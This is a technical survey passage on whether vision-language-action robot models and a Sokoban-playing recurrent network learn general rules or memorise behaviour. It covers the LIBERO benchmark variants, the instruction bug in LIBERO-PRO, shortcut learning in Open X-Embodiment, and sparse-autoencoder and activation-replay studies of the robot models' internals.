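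### How a VLA works

A VLA starts from a vision-language model, a network that has learned to relate images and text from very large collections. Developers then train it on robot demonstrations, each labelled with an instruction. OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, produces movements much as a language model produces words (Liu, Gao and colleagues, *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). It divides the range of each number in the action into 256 bins, gives each bin its own token (the unit of text that a language model predicts), and predicts the action tokens from the image and the instruction. π₀ and π₀.₅ instead attach a second network, the action expert, which generates continuous movements by the flow method.

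Developers usually report a vision-language-action (VLA) model's performance on LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They normally test on four suites of ten tasks. In LIBERO-Object, the robot arm puts a named grocery item in a basket. In LIBERO-Spatial, it picks up a bowl from different places. The LIBERO-Goal tasks all share one scene, and the LIBERO-Long tasks have several steps.

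LIBERO's test scenes are very close to its training scenes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task, with the objects moved by amounts too small to notice. This helps explain why the lookup policy of Grachev and colleagues did so well on the benchmark.

### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues built an altered version of the benchmark with four kinds of change:

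- The objects have a different colour, texture or size.
- The objects start in different positions.
- The instruction has new wording, or asks for a new task.
- The environment has a different background or lighting.

OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅ all scored above 90% on the original tasks. When objects changed places, OpenVLA and π₀ fell to 0%, and the best result for π₀.₅ was 38%, on LIBERO-Goal. All three also scored close to 0% on new tasks. Changes in appearance or wording lowered scores much less.

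Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised action sequences and layouts. In individual runs, a robot told to put salad dressing in the basket made nearly the same movement after the dressing was replaced with alphabet soup, after it was removed, and after the instruction was replaced with a string of random letters. One model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in a single instruction.

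### The wrong instruction

Part of this collapse may come from a fault in LIBERO-PRO's released test code. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain that the code takes the instruction from the task file's name, which stays the same when the task changes. A robot could therefore be told to move a bowl but scored on whether it moved a plate. LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the fault.

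The fault affects the tests of new wording and new tasks, and it makes the wording test repeat the original instruction. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) cites an independent re-test of π₀.₅ in which the correct instructions raised success on new tasks from 4% to 26% and left success on new wording at 96%. Chen and colleagues also measured 26% on new tasks. To check that the tasks were possible, they wrote a program that read the target from the corrected instruction and knew the exact position of every object. The program succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts at the new LIBERO-Object tasks, while π₀.₅ succeeded in 11% of its attempts.

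The results for moved objects are still valid because those tests use the original instructions. But nobody has established which instructions the models on LIBERO-PRO's public leaderboard received, so their near-zero scores on new tasks are unreliable. The random-letters result is also doubtful if the letters passed through the same code.

### LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 10,030 altered tasks, changing seven factors one at a time, and tested ten models on them. The table gives the average drop in success rate across all ten models and the success rates of two, OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA) and π₀. On the original tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97% and π₀ scored 94%.

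| Factor changed | Average loss (percentage points) | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 60% | 16% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37% | 7% |
| Image noise | 40 | 77% | 79% |
| Object layout | 30 | 77% | 70% |
| Lighting | 30 | 86% | 80% |
| Instruction wording | 25 | 82% | 61% |
| Background | 23 | 92% | 79% |

A camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 17% of the time after the viewpoint changed. In tests that changed the layout, several models performed well with extra objects but much worse when the target moved.

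The small loss from new wording does not show that the models understood the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO-Object but fell sharply on LIBERO-Long. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

### What counts as memorisation

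These failures have at least three possible causes, each of which would produce different movements. If a policy ignores the instruction, the robot will keep doing its usual task when asked to do another, but it may still follow an object that moves. OpenVLA-OFT behaved this way on LIBERO-Object, where the scene is usually enough to identify the task. Ignoring the instruction would not work on LIBERO-Goal, because its ten tasks share a scene.

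When Singh and Kanjilal moved the target in LIBERO-Object, π₀.₅ succeeded in about 91% of attempts after a 7 cm move, 60% after 14 cm and 9% after 28 cm. A fixed movement would miss an object 14 cm away, so π₀.₅ must have corrected its movement. The correction worked only over a limited distance, as a local response would. Zhou and colleagues saw robots reach for the object's old position, as they would if the policy ignored where the object was, but this does not describe π₀.₅ well.

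A policy can also fail because the images are unfamiliar. Moving the camera changes every image but not the movement the robot has to make, so a robot that replayed a memorised movement without looking would still succeed. The large drops in performance in the camera test are evidence against blind replay, as is the fall to almost zero when Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black frames. But the drops in the camera test could come from either a policy that finds its action by comparing images or one that has a good rule for reaching objects but cannot locate them from a new angle. Results from a new starting pose are harder to interpret because it changes both the images and the required movement.

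Chen and colleagues examined what π₀.₅ does when it fails by labelling 381 attempts at altered tasks. The robot carried out the original task in 52% of them, another demonstrated task in 15% and a mixture of tasks in 1%. It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27%, and moved without any coherent pattern in only 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the attempts and agreed in 91% of cases on whether the robot had followed a familiar behaviour. The percentages depend on which changes the researchers chose, but the individual tests are informative:

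- When several parts of a LIBERO-Goal instruction changed, the robot carried out a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 attempts. The instruction therefore influenced what it did.
- When the target moved by 10 cm, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 attempts.
- When the target changed places with another object, the robot made its usual choice in 25 of 30 attempts.
- When the researchers made the swap and then shifted the wrong object by 10 cm, the robot followed the wrong object in all nine attempts.

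Chen and colleagues conclude that π₀.₅ uses the instruction to select a familiar movement, then uses vision to adjust it. Interventions on the model's internal features support this conclusion. "Memorisation" therefore fairly describes how the model chooses among movements, but not how it carries them out.

### Why the demonstrations allow it

In LIBERO's demonstrations, each instruction is paired with a narrow set of similar movements. A policy that uses the instruction to select a movement can therefore fit the demonstrations as well as one that locates the named object. Both policies would also fit additional demonstrations of the same kind. When Chen and colleagues trained on 25% to 100% of the original demonstrations, the success rate with swapped objects or new tasks was always at least 34 percentage points lower than on the original tasks.

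Adding demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement, mostly made by mirroring the scene and the robot's path, raised average success with swapped objects from 36% to 56% for the same number of training steps. Success reached 59% when each training step also used matching pairs of original and altered demonstrations.

The model has to be able to tell from the images which movement is needed. In one early version, mirroring from front to back left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

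A test on a physical robot gave a clearer result because the number of demonstrations stayed at 400. With objects in new positions, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts after training on one layout and 30 of 40 after training on four. With paired training on four layouts, it succeeded in 35.

Retraining improved the policy's response to new destinations but not to new objects. When LIBERO-Spatial instructions named a new destination, the retrained policy wrongly placed the bowl at the original destination in 3 of 30 attempts, compared with 29 before retraining. When the instructions named a different object, the robot still picked up the bowl. The added demonstrations had varied where the destinations were, but every LIBERO-Spatial instruction in training named the bowl.

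### The newest scores

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that an untrained action expert can learn to rely on images alone because each demonstration contains many images and actions but only one instruction. They first train the action expert without instructions and then add language.

Singh and Kanjilal's RageVLA has only 0.21 billion parameters. Its main version trained on 132,610 synthetic demonstrations, made with the same geometric relation as those in *DemoGen*. A separate perception network turns the main camera image into a list of objects and their positions, with a median error below 3 mm.

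The table gives average success over the four suites. The rows marked "corrected" come from Chen and colleagues' tests with the correct instructions, which RageVLA's tests also used.

| Model | New appearance | New wording | Swapped positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, leaderboard | 93% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| π₀.₅, leaderboard | 96% | 96% | 21% | 1% |
| π₀.₅, corrected | 87% | 96% | 27% | 26% |
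| GR00T-N1.7, corrected | 77% | 92% | 1% | 20% |
| APT | not reported | not reported | 27% | 28% |
| RageVLA | 72% | 93% | 59% | 52% |

Xu and colleagues report averages of 27% for APT and 11% for π₀.₅ on the last two columns. Their figures for π₀.₅ match the leaderboard, but the corrected figures average 26%, so the faulty instructions may account for most of APT's lead. A separate pick-and-place test is better evidence for their method because it compares versions of the same network. Training the action expert first raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84%, and from 34% to 58% when the environment was also new.

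RageVLA's lead is too large for the fault to explain. Its overall score, which also includes changes of environment, is 0.72, compared with 0.53 for π₀.₅ on the leaderboard. A version with a larger action network reached 0.73.

### Has RageVLA learned a rule?

Singh and Kanjilal tested what RageVLA's actions depend on by giving each object on the list another object's position while leaving the camera images unchanged. Success on LIBERO-Object fell from 96.5% to 21.5% in the original layouts, where replaying a memorised movement would have worked. They conclude that the policy acts on the positions it receives.

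This rules out a fixed movement for each task, but not a lookup table that stores a movement for every object position, which would also go wrong when given false positions. RageVLA's success with displaced objects does not rule out a lookup table either. It still succeeded in 86.5% of attempts when the target moved 28 cm along one axis of the tabletop, but most of its training layouts placed objects randomly anywhere within the arm's reach. This random placement could also produce the swapped layouts.

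The scores are consistent with wider training coverage. Singh and Kanjilal varied positions, rooms, table surfaces and wording in training, but not the colour or texture of objects. RageVLA does worse than π₀.₅ when appearance changes. On new LIBERO-Goal tasks it scores 20%, slightly below π₀.₅'s 22% in the independent re-test. As with *DemoGen*, only a test on a part of the table left out of training would show whether the network itself has learned the rule.

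ASPIRE, a 2026 system, instead puts the rule in a program that people can read, which a language model writes and debugs for each task. It also has high success with moved objects and new tasks, but its scores are not directly comparable because it uses depth measurements and its own test layouts.

### Shortcuts from fragmented data

VLAs usually learn from much more data than LIBERO contains, but a large dataset can have the same weakness. Open X-Embodiment, a collection widely used to train robot models, has over a million episodes from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 of its datasets and found that the images within each were very similar, while different datasets hardly overlapped. The background or camera angle can then reveal which dataset a scene comes from, and so which task is likely. In a simulated test,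 three models trained on the collection were asked to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset, but all three picked up a Coke can, a task from another.

Xing and colleagues call this shortcut learning and measure the opportunity for it with

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where u is something that matters for the task, such as the object's position, and v is something that doesn't, such as the camera angle. H is entropy, a measure of variety, and I(u, v) is the amount of information that one gives about the other. For two datasets of equal size with no positions or angles in common,

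Ī = 4/(C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of position and angle within each dataset. With one position and one angle per dataset, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the angle reveals the position completely. With four equally common positions and four equally common angles in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and Ī is 1/3. The angle still reveals the dataset, but that leaves four possible positions. If both datasets used the same positions and angles equally often, the angle would reveal nothing.

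They tested this in LIBERO by training on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera angles and object positions, and then swapping the angles between the sets. A diffusion policy, a small VLA and π₀ all learned the shortcut when each set varied little and the two sets differed a lot. Varying the angles more within each set, or making them more similar across the sets, reduced the models' reliance on the shortcut. Adding more object positions helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy, which received no instructions.

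Adding variety to the training data hurt generalisation when it created a new shortcut. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, the small VLA's success rate with angles swapped between tasks fell to zero.

They also trained π₀ on a physical robot with one object filmed from one angle and a second object filmed from another. When they swapped the angles, π₀ succeeded 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations of a third object filmed from both angles raised the success rate to 75% and removed the shortcut. This remedy resembles moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels, because in both cases the new examples separate two cues that had always occurred together.

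### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

Developers can adapt a VLA to a new task by supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation learning on demonstrations, or by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues compared the two on a simulated task in which OpenVLA had to put an object on a plate. Supervised training used 16,000 demonstrations from a planning program, and adding more did not help. Reinforcement learning began with 140 demonstrations, then used PPO with a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it. Both methods trained with 16 objects, 16 table appearances and varied positions.

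The last two columns show how much of its success under training conditions each policy kept after a change.

| Test | Supervised | Reinforcement | Kept, supervised | Kept, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78% | 94% | | |
| New table appearance | 72% | 84% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong texture over objects and arm | 56% | 63% | 71% | 67% |
| New instruction wording | 67% | 89% | 86% | 95% |
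| Unseen object | 45% | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| Object and plate outside the training area | 57% | 81% | 73% | 86% |
| New starting pose | 34% | 80% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moves during the attempt | 29% | 75% | 37% | 79% |

Reinforcement learning gave little or no extra robustness to visual changes, a moderate advantage with new objects and wording, and a large one when the robot had to move differently. Liu and colleagues attribute the large advantage to broader coverage during trial and error. The arm passed through more of the workspace and practised recovering from failed grasps, while the planner's demonstrations stayed close to efficient paths. The states visited in training mattered in the same way for linear controllers. Human demonstrations might have included more recoveries, so the advantage over them could be smaller.

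Reinforcement learning on narrow experience does not produce a global rule. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, gave π₀.₅ one demonstration of each LIBERO-Long task and then trained it with reinforcement learning. Average success rose from 34% to 91%. But when they swapped the positions of two objects in five of the tasks, success on those five fell from 89% to 0%. Gradually widening the range of starting positions during training, without further demonstrations, did help with large displacements. It recovered most of the advantage of a policy trained on 50 demonstrations.

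## Memorised and general features inside robot models

Chen and colleagues concluded, mainly from the robot's movements, that π₀.₅ selects a familiar movement and then adjusts it to what the cameras show. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (2026), Swann, McGranahan and colleagues looked for memorisation inside π₀.₅ and OpenVLA by recording the networks' internal activations while the robots worked. They found that most of the patterns in these activations were specific to particular demonstrations, while a few recurred across many tasks and scenes.

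### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a transformer turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations. A single number usually has no clear meaning, because the network can store many concepts as overlapping combinations of the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few fixed patterns, called features. Researchers train it without labels, on activations recorded from a trained model.

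For an activation x, the SAEs of Swann and colleagues compute

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x)) and x̂ = W_dec z.

The matrix W_enc gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU removes any that are negative. Each column of W_dec holds the pattern of one feature, and z contains the amount of each pattern in the sum. Training adjusts both matrices to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x. (The SAE also centres x and scales it to a standard length before encoding it.)

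Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and the SAE has three features, with patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the activation is (3, 4) and each feature's score is the sum of the products of matching entries, the scores are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, only the highest-scoring feature, the third, stays active, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduces (3, 4) exactly. If this feature were active whenever the gripper closed, a researcher might call it a grasp feature.

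People name the features by judgement, and Swann and colleagues caution on the project's website that nothing guarantees a feature matches a single human concept. They therefore checked the episodes in which each feature was most active, and retrained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) from several random seeds to confirm that the main features reappeared.

### Four statistics for each feature

Swann and colleagues studied two versions of π₀.₅, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID, a collection of about 75,000 real robot episodes from many places. At each time step, they averaged the activations over all image and text tokens, which gave one list of 2,048 numbers for a layer of PaliGemma, the model's vision-language backbone. The sparse autoencoder for that layer had 2,048 features, of which at most 100 could be active at once.

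They summarised each feature's behaviour with four statistics:

- Episode coverage, c, is the fraction of episodes in which the feature is active at least once.
- Mean onset count, o, is how many times the feature switches on per episode. It switches on above 0.1 and off when it returns to zero.
- Mean activation magnitude, a, is its average peak activation.
- Relative run length, ℓ, is the average length of an active stretch, as a fraction of the episode.

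The last three are averages over only the episodes in which the feature is active.

Here are invented traces for two features in four episodes of ten steps each.

| Episode | Grasp feature | Single-episode feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cup onto plate | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0 throughout |
| Bowl onto stove | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 for nine steps, then 0 |
| Soup into basket | 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0 throughout |
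| Closing a drawer | 0 throughout | 0 throughout |

The grasp feature switches on briefly when the gripper grasps an object and again when it puts the object down. A third invented feature responds to the robot's starting pose, with an activation of 0.5 in the first two steps of all four episodes.

To turn the statistics into a label, Swann and colleagues examined some features by hand. They compared each feature's activation with the video of an episode, then looked up the episodes in which it was strongest. They labelled a feature general if its bursts matched the same kind of event across varied episodes. They labelled it memorised if it stayed active for long stretches and its strongest episodes came from at most two scenes. Ambiguous features were left out. With 15 features of each kind per dataset, they fitted a logistic regression, P(general) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where

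- for LIBERO, s = −4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36ℓ
- for DROID, s = −1.78 + 0.74o + 2.36c + 0.35a − 1.04ℓ

A feature counts as general if its score is above one half. The invented features score as follows.

| | Grasp | Single-episode | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode coverage | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean onset count | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean activation magnitude | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative run length | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
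| Score, LIBERO formula | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Score, DROID formula | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

Both formulas class the grasp feature as general and the single-episode feature as memorised. They disagree about the starting-pose feature.

### The share classed as general

Swann and colleagues applied the formulas to every active feature in four layers of PaliGemma and five layers of OpenVLA.

| Model | Episodes analysed | Tasks | Features | General | Share |
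|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, LIBERO | 1,693 | 40 | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π₀.₅, DROID | 2,000 | 1,545 | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 428 | 10 | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |

Memorised features can still be easy to interpret. In a random sample of 120 features from the three models, 95 had a recognisable meaning, often just a particular scene or episode. Some features fall between memorised and general. One DROID feature was most active when the robot grasped chess pieces in a certain office, but was also weakly active for chess boards elsewhere.

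The clearest general features follow the stages of a task. One LIBERO feature switches on at each grasp and each placement, so it activates twice when the robot moves one object and four times when it moves two. Another is active while the robot carries an object and grows stronger as the object approaches its destination. A feature that marks the steps between subtasks switched on 16 times in a DROID episode where the robot moved eight bottles.

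### What the counts leave uncertain

The classifier matched the hand labels for all 30 LIBERO features and 29 of the 30 DROID features, each time predicting a feature it had not been fitted to. This accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because Swann and colleagues consulted the same kinds of statistics when they assigned the labels, and excluding ambiguous features made the test easier. All the labels for a dataset also came from a single layer.

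The LIBERO formula can score features that switch on once per episode too low. Even if such a feature is active in every episode, it needs a peak activation of about 1 to be classified as general. Swann and colleagues give a real example, a feature that responds to the robot's home position. It appears in 73% of LIBERO episodes regardless of scene or task and looks general to a human, but the formula scores it only 0.27. The DROID formula would score it 0.64 from the same statistics. Some of the gap between 2.6% and 10.8% could therefore come from the formulas rather than the models.

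A varied dataset can also make a general feature look memorised, because coverage depends on how often the relevant event occurs. One DROID feature is active when the robot grasps a metal, glass, paper or plastic lid. Few of the sampled tasks involve lids, so its coverage is 0.23 and its score is 0.18. In a dataset where nearly every task involved a lid, the same feature would count as general. This bias lowers the number of DROID features counted as general, so the true gap could also be larger than the measured one.

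The OpenVLA count is the hardest to interpret because it uses the formula fitted to π₀.₅'s LIBERO features and comes from only ten tasks. Swann and colleagues also describe the model as fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, but they recorded its activations on LIBERO-Goal.

The shares of memorised and general features can change substantially with the method. In a later study, *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) added three statistics about future states and actions, labelled 222 LIBERO features from seven models, and fitted a new classifier. They classed 64.1% of π₀.₅'s image features on LIBERO as memorised, whereas Swann and colleagues reported 97.4% for the model's backbone. The two studies used different layers as well as different classifiers, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

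On RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, the memorised share of π₀.₅'s image features rose to 95.5%, while that of its action features fell from 44.4% to 19.6%. More tasks therefore do not always come with a larger share of general features, although RoboTwin also had its own classifier, which could affect the comparison. The memorised share is also a poor predictor of success on the standard tasks. X-VLA, another robot model, succeeded in 95.8% of LIBERO attempts with 99.4% of its image features classed as memorised, while π₀ succeeded in 66.9% with 67.4% classed as memorised.

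### Knowledge insulation

Ordinary fine-tuning lets the action expert's errors change the vision-language backbone, which can damage what the backbone learned from images and text. Knowledge insulation blocks these changes, but the backbone still learns about movement by predicting actions as tokens.

Swann and colleagues compared the generality scores of features in one PaliGemma layer across several DROID models. With ordinary fine-tuning, the median score was 0.190 after 10,000 steps and between 0.179 and 0.181 from 30,000 to 90,000 steps. With knowledge insulation, the median was 0.206. Coverage fell and run length rose during ordinary fine-tuning, while insulation reversed both trends.

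The effect is in the direction expected if insulation protects general features, but it is small. Every median is far below one half, so most features in every model count as memorised. Swann and colleagues call the evidence weak. According to their appendix, the two π₀.₅ models in the main counts were also trained with knowledge insulation. If so, models trained with insulation still had memorised shares of 97% on LIBERO and 89% on DROID.

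### Steering a robot with one feature

A feature that is active during every grasp might merely accompany grasping. To find out whether it can affect the robot's movements, researchers add its pattern to the activations while the robot works:

y′ = y + αv,

where y is the activation, v is the feature's column of W_dec and α sets the strength. This is called steering. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) had already used a related method to change the speed and direction of movements by π₀ and OpenVLA.

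Swann and colleagues steered π₀.₅ on simulated LIBERO tasks by adding a feature's pattern from the tenth time step to the end of the episode. One feature is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. When they added its pattern, the robot approached the object and hovered over it without picking it up. When they added the pattern of the feature for carrying an object, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. In one episode it ran into the basket and pushed it aside. Each feature had the same effect on all three tasks they tried.

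These experiments show that adding the pattern can cause the movement, but not how much the model relies on the feature without steering, because the added amount may be much larger than any that normally occurs. The evidence consists of example trajectories and videos, without success rates over many trials. Many features with a clear meaning had weak or unpredictable effects. Steering with memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes seemed to reproduce a memorised movement, so a feature does not have to be general to affect behaviour.

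### Which features affect the actions

Counting features gives each one equal weight, however little it affects the robot. In one steering test, Swann and colleagues added random features from each layer and measured how far the arm moved. Features from the early layers of the action expert moved it most. Features from PaliGemma's last layer, layer 17, did not move it. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues explain in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) that π₀.₅ discards that layer's final output. Layer 17 is one of the four layers in the main counts, so some of the 7,175 LIBERO features and 6,649 DROID features cannot influence the robot.

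Jin and colleagues measured each feature's influence by switching features off one at a time. They found key moments in the robot's path, such as a change of direction, and grouped similar moments into events. They ranked features by how closely a spike or a step in their activation coincided with these events. For comparison, they also switched off the features with the highest average activation and others chosen at random. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO.

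| Part of the model | No change | Event-linked feature off | Highly active feature off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π₀.₅ backbone, layer 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| π₀.₅ action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |

In OpenVLA, event-linked features mattered much more than features that were just very active. In π₀.₅'s action expert, removing a single highly ranked feature usually stopped the robot from succeeding at all. Removing one from the backbone had little effect, perhaps because other features carry similar information. All of Swann and colleagues' counts for π₀.₅ come from the backbone, where single features had the least effect in this test.

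The most influential features may also be among the more general ones. Jin and colleagues switched off features chosen for their link to one task's events in OpenVLA and in π₀.₅'s action expert. In both, success fell by almost the same amount on that task and on others in the same suite. A model could therefore contain thousands of memorised features and still depend heavily on a few that many tasks share. But tasks within a LIBERO suite often have similar scenes and movements, so features shared among them may be only modestly general.

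Some features change how a robot performs a task without making it fail. Amplifying one action-expert feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher on average. All 20 attempts succeeded, so the success rate alone would not have shown this effect.

Averaging over tokens creates another problem for the counts. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes replacing π₀.₅'s activations with an SAE's reconstructions while the robot worked. When the SAE used averages over all tokens, as Swann and colleagues' main SAEs did, replacing any of the first 13 PaliGemma layers reduced success on LIBERO-Object from 87.5% to zero. Jin and colleagues' SAEs, which processed each token separately, kept success above 95% at the four backbone layers they tested. Averaging therefore removes details that the policy needs, such as which part of the image contains an object.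 It affects the steering results less, because steering adds a pattern to the original activations without replacing them.

### Replaying one task's activations in another

In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during task A and inserted them step by step while the model was doing task B in a different scene. They did not divide the activations into features. For π₀.₅, they replaced the outputs of layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at every action position. The robot's actions resembled those for task A more than those for task B in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and it completed task B in only 2.6%.

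Inserting random activations of the same size produced no preference for task A, so the effect depended on the content of the recording. Grant and colleagues conclude that the model represents movements as programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace, and that this explains why it fails so often when objects are moved.

The 99.6% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Layer 17 is the last of the action expert's 18 layers, so replacing its output largely determines the action. The procedure is close to replaying recorded motor commands, which would make even a policy with a perfect global rule fail in the same way. In system 2, for example, the rule u = −2x gives −2 at x = 1. If an experimenter inserts that −2 at x = 10, the state goes to 18 even though the rule is correct.

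In a test on a physical arm, Grant and colleagues moved an object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. When they inserted the recorded activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, whereas without them it went to the new one. The recorded activations were tied to fixed coordinates, but the policy running normally could correct for a move of this size. Chen and colleagues also found this for a 10 cm move in simulation.

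The results also vary between models. The inserted task prevailed in 52.1% of episodes on SmolVLA, a smaller robot model. On GR00T N1.5, it prevailed in 57.0% when Grant and colleagues compared actions, but in 6.7% when they compared gripper velocity and counted near-ties.

### Vision and language

In an early version of the study, based on three models, Grant and colleagues wrote that vision "completely dominates" language. In the later version, which covers more models, they narrowed the claim to say that language matters mainly when the scene does not identify the task. The main evidence comes from giving models an empty instruction.

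| LIBERO suite | π₀.₅, correct instruction | π₀.₅, empty | OpenVLA-OFT, correct instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 91% | 32% | 100% | 96% |
| Spatial | 91% | 55% | 92% | 58% |
| Goal | 93% | 6% | 98% | 12% |

With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅ both did worst on LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction distinguishes the tasks. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well without the instruction, but π₀.₅'s success rate fell by 59 percentage points and SmolVLA's fell from 89% to zero. Vision therefore does not completely dominate language in these models, although an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input, which could lower success by itself.

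A policy can need an instruction without understanding it. When Grant and colleagues told π₀.₅ not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. Apparently, the words naming the task selected the usual movement and "do not" had no effect. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' conclusion.

Grant and colleagues could also select the task without an instruction. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, π₀.₅ completed the intended LIBERO-Goal task in 12 of 150 attempts. They then added a single pattern to the instruction tokens in an early layer of PaliGemma, calculated from the difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler. Success rose to 113 of 150, compared with 6 for a random pattern of the same size and 139 for the real instruction. They tested the pattern in the same scenes they had calculated it from, so the robot only had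 to choose a task it could already do and did not need any new movement.

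## A Sokoban network that learned a planning procedure

Each level of the puzzle game Sokoban needs a new sequence of moves, so choosing among familiar movements, as π₀.₅ did, is not enough. Researchers have identified individual weights that account for much of how one trained network puts these sequences together, which gives unusually direct evidence about whether a trained policy follows a rule.

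### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard training levels have four boxes on a 10 by 10 board. The outermost squares are always walls, which leaves an 8 by 8 playing area.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It has three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each of the 32 numbers, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board called a channel. To update a square, a layer mainly combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using small grids of weights called kernels, which are the same for every square. The three layers run in order, three times for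 each move, and a final stage turns the result into a step up, down, left or right.

The network learns by reinforcement learning alone, with no built-in rules of Sokoban or program for searching through moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a version with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels for two billion moves. It received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

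Guez and colleagues' network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, which memorising the training levels can't explain. An agent with a built-in model for simulating future moves solved 84%, and a network with memory but no map of the board solved 74%. When training used only 10,000 levels, the network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one update per move. Increasing the number of boxes from four to seven reduced the larger network's performance by 3.5% and the smaller version's by 18.5%.

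### Thinking time and pacing

A planning procedure should do better with more time. To test this, Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still at the start of a level while the network kept updating its memory. Up to ten of these "thinking steps" raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. In the 2024 replication, six thinking steps raised it by 4.7%, and more than 16 brought a slight decline.

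The extra time mainly prevented greedy mistakes. In levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, without them it put its first box on a target about four moves too early, which often blocked the way for another box.

The network also gains time without help. It sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though each step costs 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five moves, when a wrong push can still ruin everything. Some cycles could be accidents, so they ran three checks:

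- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.
- They trained new networks that could choose to stand still at a lower cost than moving. As standing still got cheaper, it replaced many of the steps spent in cycles, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

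These results make it likely that most pacing serves to give the network more time to compute. They don't show what it computes, and a set of heuristics that improves with repetition could produce the same behaviour.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for the plan inside a DRC network. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal numbers. One kind of probe took the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square and predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another kind predicted which side the agent would next step onto the square from.

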